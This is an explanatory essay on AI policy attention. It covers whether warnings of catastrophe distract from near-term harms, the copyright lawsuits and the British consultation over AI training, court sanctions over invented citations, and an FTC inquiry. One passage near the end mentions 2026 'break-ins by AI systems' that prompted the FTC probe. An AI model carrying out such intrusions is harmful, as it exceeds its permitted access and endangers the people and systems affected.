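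A warning can also help large companies if other people act on it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That could happen even if nobody intended it. Lawmakers can therefore ask who would gain from a rule an executive wants, and whether it would be worth having if somebody else had proposed it, without having to decide whether the executive is sincere.

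It is uncertain whether AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, lists SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI and the proposed six-month pause among the safety measures that critics have defeated. The warnings have therefore led to few strict rules so far that could protect a company's market. Experiments on readers can show how a warning affects their worries, but evidence of a company's gain would have to come from its sales, its share price or the law.

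Taking a cautious position on AI can also hurt a company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. This shows that Anthropic would accept some losses for its principles, but the dispute was about military uses of AI, not extinction.

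### The accusation against donors

In 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company sells to many start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense, and pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Sacks also accused donors that year of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI, basing the claim on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on funding.

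Donors can hardly have created AI researchers' fear of catastrophe, which existed before they spent much on AI safety and did not rise with their spending over the next several years. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The following year, all AI safety work cost only about $9 million. By 2023 funders were spending far more, yet the median was still 5%. The comparison isn't exact, because AI Impacts had by then widened the survey from two publication venues to six.

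Public opinion is harder to trace, but much of the public's concern is about subjects that these donors seldom emphasise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs to AI, including his own. Campaigns about extinction are unlikely to be the source of that concern.

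Donors can still make an existing worry more prominent by paying for research, fellowships and videos. That is a weaker accusation than Sacks's, but the evidence for it is much better. Companies that oppose regulation also make a worry more prominent when they pay influencers to talk about losing to China.

People also suspect AI Impacts of trying to please its funders. It answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. But the money may be easy to find because donors like the subject, so this answer isn't very reassuring. AI Impacts' better defence is that it paid respondents about $100,000 in total, which made it harder for a worried minority to dominate the results.

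TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Sacks and China both judge the warnings by who might benefit, but Sacks fears they will hold American AI back, while China suspects they serve American interests.

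## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from near-term harms

Warnings of catastrophe could draw attention away from near-term harms even if everyone who gives them is sincere. In a 2023 Scientific American article, the AI ethics researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Other proponents of this distraction hypothesis are concerned with the public, journalists or funders rather than regulators. The hypothesis could be true of only some of these groups.

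| What is limited | What would count as displacement |
|---|---|
| A reader's concern | People who read about catastrophe worry less about near-term harms than similar people who don't |
| News space | Editors run fewer stories on near-term harms than they would have run without the warnings |
| Research money | Funders drop or turn down work on near-term harms to pay for work on catastrophe |
| Legislative time | Lawmakers delay, weaken or abandon measures on near-term harms because they are busy with catastrophe |

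Researchers can test whether warnings about catastrophe draw readers' attention away from near-term harms by showing the warnings to some people and not to others. For newspapers, foundations and parliaments, they usually have to infer this effect from trends, and a fall in near-term harms' share of attention isn't enough on its own to establish it.

### Evidence from older issues

Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that agenda setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Survey respondents named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when they could name as many as they liked.

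Zhu tested the idea with a model of how public concern about an issue changes from one week to the next. With two issues, A and B, it comes to this:

change in concern about A = b × (news about A × concern about B) − c × (news about B × concern about A)

The first part represents people who turn from B to A because of news about A, and the second represents people who turn from A to B. The numbers b and c measure the strength of each shift. Zhu applied the model to 48 weeks of news and polls from 1990 and 1991, using the three issues that most worried Americans at the time: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession.

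The deficit and the war did take concern from each other. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about damage to the economy. Zhu still considered competition the norm because four of the six relationships pointed that way, although two of those four weren't statistically significant.

Near-term and catastrophic AI harms are at least as closely related as a budget deficit and a recession, so a story about one could remind readers of the other. The zero-sum rule, that attention to one issue takes attention from another, is least reliable for closely related issues like these.

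*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's worry and attention during the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less attention to climate change, but they didn't worry about it less. An experiment that measures only worry could therefore miss a loss of attention.

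### Three experiments on readers

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
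- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each study, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the items would differ in content but not in tone. Three groups each read five items on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

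In Study 1, participants then rated AI's *capability* to cause different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 they asked instead about *likelihood*, the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three ratings.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

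| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
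| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes for immediate risks are positive, though only the one in Study 1 is statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from these risks, the changes would be negative. In Study 3, participants also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact. That is strange if the existential outcomes included human extinction, and it suggests that people used the scale loosely.

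The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value is too close to 0.05 to justify dismissing the result on that ground alone. A better reason to doubt it is that it didn't recur in Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among its participants. But those participants were all in the United States, while half of Study 2's were in the United Kingdom, so a distraction effect among British readers remains possible. The studies also differed in format, as participants rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk in Study 2 and all of the statements in Study 3.

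The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the debate as a whole, because by 2024 many people in the control group had probably already seen warnings of extinction. The experiments compared people who had just read five more such items with people who hadn't.

The participants also could not choose which article to read. Outside an experiment, someone who spends ten minutes on a story about extinction may skip one about faulty medical advice, and still rate medical errors highly if a researcher asks. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank outcomes by impact, which forced them to place some outcomes above others, but the article reports only the ratings.

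Editors, funders and legislators have limited space, money and time, while participants in an experiment can rate every harm as a serious concern. A senator can be as worried about biased hiring software as before and still use the committee's only free afternoon to discuss bioweapons. The experiments are indirectly relevant to that decision, because politicians have a reason to keep working on near-term harms if their voters still care about them.

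All of this evidence also predates the AI incidents of 2026. The 2024 headlines about catastrophe were mostly predictions. People may react differently to warnings about loss of control once they can connect them with actual events.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the study by admitting he had been wrong that attention to catastrophe distracts from near-term harms. He had already changed his mind more than a year earlier, because the AI safety and AI ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts to influence policy, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

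### Searches and news after the 2023 warnings

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) looked outside the laboratory for evidence that attention to existential risk had displaced attention to current harms. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety community, complained that people on both sides had asserted their view without checking it. The article examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism.

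Grunewald used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. The model adjusted for general interest in AI, which can raise both at once. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in each topic normally varies. The middle column shows the estimated effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk. The last column compares searches after the spring 2023 warnings with searches between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

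| Search topic | Estimated effect | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |

Grunewald named copyright as the only possible case of distraction, but the uncertainty range for "AI ethics" (−0.24 to −0.02) is also entirely below zero. Searches for both topics still rose strongly, so the extinction debate at most slowed their growth.

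The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing except interest in AI affects both kinds of search. Grunewald accepted that this was false and called the evidence weak. A war or an election, for example, could draw people away from every AI topic. Interest in extinction and in bias would fall together, which could hide real competition between them.

Critics of the warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Narayanan, Bender and Meredith Whittaker. The warnings may have caused some of this growth by giving reporters a reason to look for someone who disagreed. But people who follow a critic because of the debate about extinction won't necessarily read that critic's research on bias.

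*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports later search data, up to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, and stayed low afterwards. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. A harm that had already happened seems to have brought some attention to catastrophic risk, much as war news once raised concern about the recession.

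News coverage shows a similar pattern, though one finding could fit displacement. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to recognise standard situations in the wording of articles before and after ChatGPT's launch. The share of passages about warnings rose by as much as threefold, while the share about someone being in a bad situation fell to 61% of its earlier level. The researchers couldn't explain the fall. Perhaps journalists moved from describing problems to predicting them. But AI coverage as a whole grew tenfold, so if articles stayed about the same length, the number of passages about people in bad situations still rose roughly sixfold.

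Existential risk also received less coverage than critics feared. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, it appeared in 7.2% of articles on AI's negative effects, compared with 25.3% for economic harms, 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. These figures cover 2022 to 2024 as a whole, so they can't show whether discrimination would have received more coverage without the warnings about extinction. But they make it unlikely that coverage of extinction displaced most coverage of discrimination.

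### Grants and laws

Grunewald found that two well-known organisations working on present harms received larger grants after the warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings.

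Later funding commitments support the same conclusion. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without a timetable. The $500 million Humanity AI pledge followed in 2025, though the two pledges may include some of the same money. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited nonprofits to apply for $10 million in grants for community projects on education, work and the arts, including projects that protect artists' work.

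Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than funding for work on near-term harms, so the share that goes to near-term work has probably fallen. Safety funding displaces that work only if the money would otherwise have gone to it. Coefficient Giving's other large causes include global health, so money it moves into AI safety would more likely have paid for mosquito nets than for research on biased algorithms. Displacement is more likely at a university department or government agency with a single budget for AI research, but Grunewald's figures don't cover either.

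US policymakers also kept working on near-term harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little of Congress's time, so the number of new bills is weak evidence of whether lawmakers had time to pass them.

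Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on near-term harms from deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. He objected partly that a law aimed at the largest models would overlook the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. Swoboda and colleagues still expect some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might put cleaner training data first, while one worried about extinction might think that was of little use.

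In Grunewald's review, the best evidence that attention to catastrophe distracts from near-term harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international and national processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a summit also gives an issue publicity that a routine process doesn't.

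Grunewald came to think that arguing about whether catastrophic risks distract from near-term harms draws attention away from the question of how large each risk is. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible will consider any time spent on it wasted, even if near-term harms get no less attention as a result.

### Campaigners who change the subject

Some people who fear catastrophe have decided to talk about it less. Trippenbach and colleagues work for a group that campaigns on AI risk (the Seismic Foundation), a campaign agency (Blue State) and a think tank (the Centre for Future Generations). They want rules that reduce the risk of extinction, and they asked which messages would get the public to demand them.

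An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

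Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons had moderate scores, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the study's abstract describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, so the ranking doesn't simply put near-term harms above catastrophic ones. People may respond to a danger they can picture, whether or not it has happened. Each theme also had only three messages, so one that did badly could greatly affect the theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real lowered the average for mental health.

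A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not how many would act on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. It is therefore doubtful that the winning theme would prompt many people to call Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms such as job losses and damage to children, then connect them to broader rules. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that lawmakers might stop at narrower rules, such as age limits for chatbots.

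They are campaigners who study persuasion, so they have an interest in finding that the right message matters, but they had no obvious reason to want their own main concern to come last. If the result is right, talk of extinction is unlikely to stop voters from thinking about jobs or children, though it could still influence officials, whom this test did not cover.

Their advice also means that fear of catastrophe can lead campaigners to move attention *towards* near-term harms. Only some harms benefit, since campaigners choose them for their power to mobilise people. The six themes did not include copyright, unreliable output or biased decisions, so a campaign built on these results would have no particular reason to mention those harms.

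Alliances between the two sides have since become more common. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped set up, brings together more than 50 organisations. It develops campaigns from messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

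Such an alliance can bring more attention to every member's cause, but legislative time remains limited. If lawmakers will take up only one AI bill in a session, the actors' union and PauseAI may still disagree about which one it should be.

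## How copyright and reliability gain or lack attention

Copyright is a regular subject of lawsuits, hearings and official consultations, while governments pay much less attention to chatbots' everyday mistakes.

The economist Mancur Olson offered a general explanation for differences like this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group whose members each have a lot at stake usually organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose unlicensed copying costs 100 publishers $5 million each a year, and false answers cost 50 million people $10 each. Each group loses $500 million in total. A publisher could sensibly spend $100,000 on a lawyer, but hardly any user would give up an afternoon to recover $10.

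### American lawsuits over training data

A copyright owner can sue without first persuading an official that the issue matters, and a judge then has to deal with the claim. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up ROSS Intelligence in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it transforms the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much of it the defendant copied; and how the copying affects the market for the original.

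Two federal judges in California applied these factors to AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training the company's models on books was fair use because the purpose was highly transformative. He ruled that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use.

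In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought the best argument against Meta was that AI could flood the market with competing books. The 13 authors who sued offered almost no evidence of this, so they lost.

After the piracy ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over damages. American law allows owners of registered works to claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving how much money they lost. The amount depends partly on whether the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 500,000 books in the case, the total could be between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement resolved the claims about piracy,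 so it didn't establish that AI companies must pay for training.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS's appeal and ruled that its copying of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool was not fair use. According to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The ruling therefore helps publishers most against direct competitors and leaves open whether companies such as OpenAI need licences.

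The largest group of cases against OpenAI could help answer that. Authors and news publishers, including the *New York Times*, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and a court in New York is handling the suits together. The cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

The publishers have already used these suits to get evidence that researchers rarely get. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see how often the model reproduced their articles. Confidentiality rules restrict who can see the logs, so the order does little to help academics who study other harms.

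### The British dispute

In Britain, copyright reached the policy agenda more through Parliament than through the courts. In December 2024, the government opened a consultation on four options: leave the law alone, require licences for all AI training, create a broad exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), or create an exception that let copyright owners opt out. The government preferred the last option.

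Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill at the same time. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made AI companies disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of these amendments several times, but the government's majority in the House of Commons rejected them. More than 400 artists and creative organisations, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter supporting Kidron.

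In Kingdon's terms, Kidron was a policy entrepreneur who had a solution ready and found a bill to attach it to. The disclosure rule failed, but the Institute for the Future of Work credits her campaign with getting the government legally required to publish a report and an economic impact assessment. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes the report as part of a parliamentary compromise.

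The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Most came from the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. Officials read every response. Tran and colleagues removed near-identical letters from their study of American comments, but in Britain such letters helped show ministers how unpopular their plan was.

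Most respondents rejected the opt-out. Creators thought it would be impractical and would reduce the value of their work, while some AI developers and researchers thought it would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. The government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option but did not choose a replacement. It called the evidence on how copyright affects AI development "limited and uncertain", and wanted to see what happened in foreign courts and in the market for licences.

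American lawsuits have influenced British policy partly by giving ministers a reason to wait. Britain's own leading case has resolved less than many people expected. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the picture agency Getty Images dropped many of its most interesting claims against Stability AI at trial, before the High Court ruled in November 2025.

Progress since March has been slow. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, enough to require a written reply but far below the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied that it was still considering such a duty and wouldn't change copyright law until it was confident the changes were workable.

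In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, and what progress it had made on a promised taskforce on labelling AI content.

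The delay favours companies that train their models abroad. British law still usually requires permission to train on copyrighted work in Britain, but the government knows of no leading general-purpose model being trained in British data centres. Companies that train in the United States can sell their models in Britain without disclosing whose work they used. British politicians have paid unusual attention to copyright, but creators still have no new right to find out whether a company copied their work.

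### Studies that interested parties paid for

Both sides supplied the government with research. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the report, cites several studies by organisations with a stake in the result:

| Who paid for or ran the study | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, which commissioned Public First | 39% of firms that mine text and data called legal risk a barrier to using more AI | The figure covers all legal risks, not only copyright |
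| CCIA, a technology trade association, which commissioned Europe Economics | 83% of 500 people in the British AI sector expected disclosure rules to delay products | CCIA's members largely support a copyright exception |
| ACT, a trade body for small technology firms | Nearly 60% of British and EU developers reported delays to launches | It is unclear how far copyright caused them |
| Independent Society of Musicians | 99% of creators surveyed said AI companies had scraped their work without consent | Creators usually can't check what a company copied |

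Other figures in the assessment suggest that some of these findings overstate the problem. Only 19% of the firms in Microsoft's survey mined text and data, so the firms that called legal risk a barrier made up about 7% of the whole sample. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, only about 1% of businesses reported that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The two questions differ, but the official figure is a better guide to how much copyright affects ordinary businesses.

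The musicians' 99% figure is just as hard to accept as a measure of copying. In a survey by a body that collects payments for artists, only 22% of respondents had identified their work as AI training material, and 63% were unsure. This result is more believable because the body had reason to report a higher number. The creators in the musicians' survey may well be right about what happened to their work, but few of them could have known.

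Supporters of creators often cite the government's valuation of Britain's creative industries at £146 billion a year. The government values the AI sector at £12 billion. But £62 billion of the creative industries' total comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Without it, the creative industries are worth £84 billion, still seven times as much as the AI sector.

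Technology companies' submissions can also help their opponents. OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 that nobody could build the best current models "without using copyrighted materials". The company was arguing for freedom to use such material, but copyright owners could quote this as an admission that AI companies depend on their work.

The government noted who had paid for the Microsoft and CCIA research, and pointed out CCIA's interest in the result. It was less careful with think tanks, calling both the Centre for British Progress and the Social Market Foundation independent without saying who funded their studies. It contrasted the Centre's prediction that full licensing would badly damage AI adoption with the Foundation's view that adoption would continue regardless.

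Officials did not put a monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option. They commissioned their own research on licensing and on how copyright affects AI businesses. Ministers had many claims from paid experts to weigh, but neither side got the law it wanted.

### The Tony Blair Institute's paper

The most contested think tank paper was *Rebooting copyright*, published in April 2025 by the Tony Blair Institute, which the former prime minister founded to advise governments. *Rebooting copyright* called an exception with an opt-out "a good starting point" but acknowledged serious problems with enforcement. The institute urged the government to go ahead in a press release, *Outdated copyright laws won't support creative sector in age of AI*. It also proposed a centre to bring AI companies and artists together.

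The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash* reports that Ed Newton-Rex accused the Tony Blair Institute of repeating a "misleading claim" that British copyright law is uncertain. Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies that license their training data. The government's later assessment partly supports both sides. It describes some points as disputed, such as the status of models trained abroad, but many copyright owners had told officials that the law was clear and that their real difficulty was enforcing it.

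Critics also pointed to the institute's main donor, Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud computing company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) found that Ellison gave $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million. The New Statesman puts the total at £257 million or more, about the same amount.

Tax filings by Ellison's foundation confirm very large payments, but not the whole sum. GrantExec's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists a $44 million grant to the institute from the 2023 filing. Kindora's page on the foundation lists three consecutive grants, including that one, totaling about $166 million. Kindora dates the largest, $70 million, to 2025, but it may belong to 2024, when the foundation's total expenses were $76.4 million, according to ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*.

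If so, that one grant equalled 43% of the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 turnover, which its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) lists as $161.3 million. In its summary of those accounts, the institute describes "a diversified funding model" and names no donor.

The filings list the grants as funding for governance work in Africa, so they aren't evidence that Ellison paid for a paper on British copyright. But Oracle has an interest in the subject, because it rents out computing power for AI and would gain if more companies trained models. Lighthouse Reports and its partner Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former staff, some of whom described the institute and Oracle as almost inseparable. This evidence makes it reasonable to treat the institute as a commercially funded expert. It doesn't show that the institute would have taken a different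 view without the money, since Blair has long been enthusiastic about technology.

Blair's institute defended its independence when the paper came out, Tech Monitor reported. *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries*, a February 2025 report by Cambridge researchers at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, had argued against its position, saying that an opt-out would damage creative workers' livelihoods, especially those of people just starting out. A year later the government abandoned its preference for the policy that Blair's institute had supported, so Ellison's money wasn't enough to secure that policy.

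### Invented citations and the courts

Legal citations are one of the few areas where officials responded quickly to unreliable AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and in June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

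On 30 May, within weeks of the false citations coming to light and before the fine, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft their filings or that they had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar certificate that November. It dropped the idea in 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. The American Bar Association took much the same position in an ethics opinion in July 2024.

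Punishments have since become harsher in some cases. A New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

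Fabricated case citations in court filings were unusually easy to police. A cited decision either exists or doesn't, and the opposing lawyer is paid to check, whereas a patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot has no opposing lawyer to check it. The judge can punish the offender immediately, and the ruling becomes a public record. These records allowed a single researcher, Damien Charlotin, to list more than 500 such cases worldwide by the end of 2025.

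Even courts depend on someone checking lawyers' work. Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI in their arguments.

The court rules apply to lawyers, not to the companies whose products generate fake cases. Those companies have been difficult to hold responsible. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT, responding to a journalist, generated a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT's output could be wrong.

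Businesses that *use* chatbots are easier to sue, but the sums are small. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. A class action could combine many claims of that size, as one did for the authors in *Bartz*. But those authors could point to the same conduct by Anthropic and a list of the files it had downloaded, while each wrong answer from a chatbot may involve a different question.

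Counting court decisions also can't show how often legal AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with it. Researchers have to test the products instead. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) found that specialised legal research tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had its own lawyers to defend its copyright against ROSS, while customers who received wrong answers relied on academics to measure the problem. These products have changed since, so the rates may now be much lower.

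### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the clearest power of any American agency to act on unreliable chatbots, as it can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

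*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said the FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

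Everyday wrong answers aren't on that list, though an earlier FTC inquiry, in 2023, asked OpenAI how it dealt with false statements about real people. Severe risks seem to have displaced reliability here, but the evidence is thin, because the full demands aren't public and the 2026 inquiry followed actual break-ins by AI systems rather than predictions of extinction.

The request for marketing materials could still draw attention to reliability. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. This approach penalizes companies for overstating accuracy, so a company that warns customers about mistakes may face little pressure to reduce them.

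### Why copyright needed so little research

The amount of technical research doesn't explain which of these harms reached the policy agenda. Strauss and colleagues found about ten times as many papers on accuracy as on copyright, yet copyright led to a national consultation and a billion-dollar settlement.

Copyright owners could make their case without measuring how AI models behave. AI companies had largely admitted copying protected works, and the dispute was over whether the law allowed it. American authors could seek statutory damages without proving their losses. Copyright owners also had unions, trade associations and famous members to speak for them, and some owned newspapers. These advantages helped copyright remain a political issue in Britain through years of warnings about AI catastrophe.

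Experts became more important once judges and ministers had to make decisions. The writers who sued Meta might have done better with an economist's study of how AI affects book sales. British ministers had thousands of responses but too little reliable evidence to choose an option. So a harm with organised victims can get attention without much research, but it may not then get a remedy.

Unreliable output usually needs research much earlier than copyright does. People have no general legal right to a correct answer from a chatbot, and a single mistake doesn't show whether a product is worse than a search engine or a tired doctor. Officials can't tell whether there is a problem to solve until someone measures how often the product fails and with what consequences.

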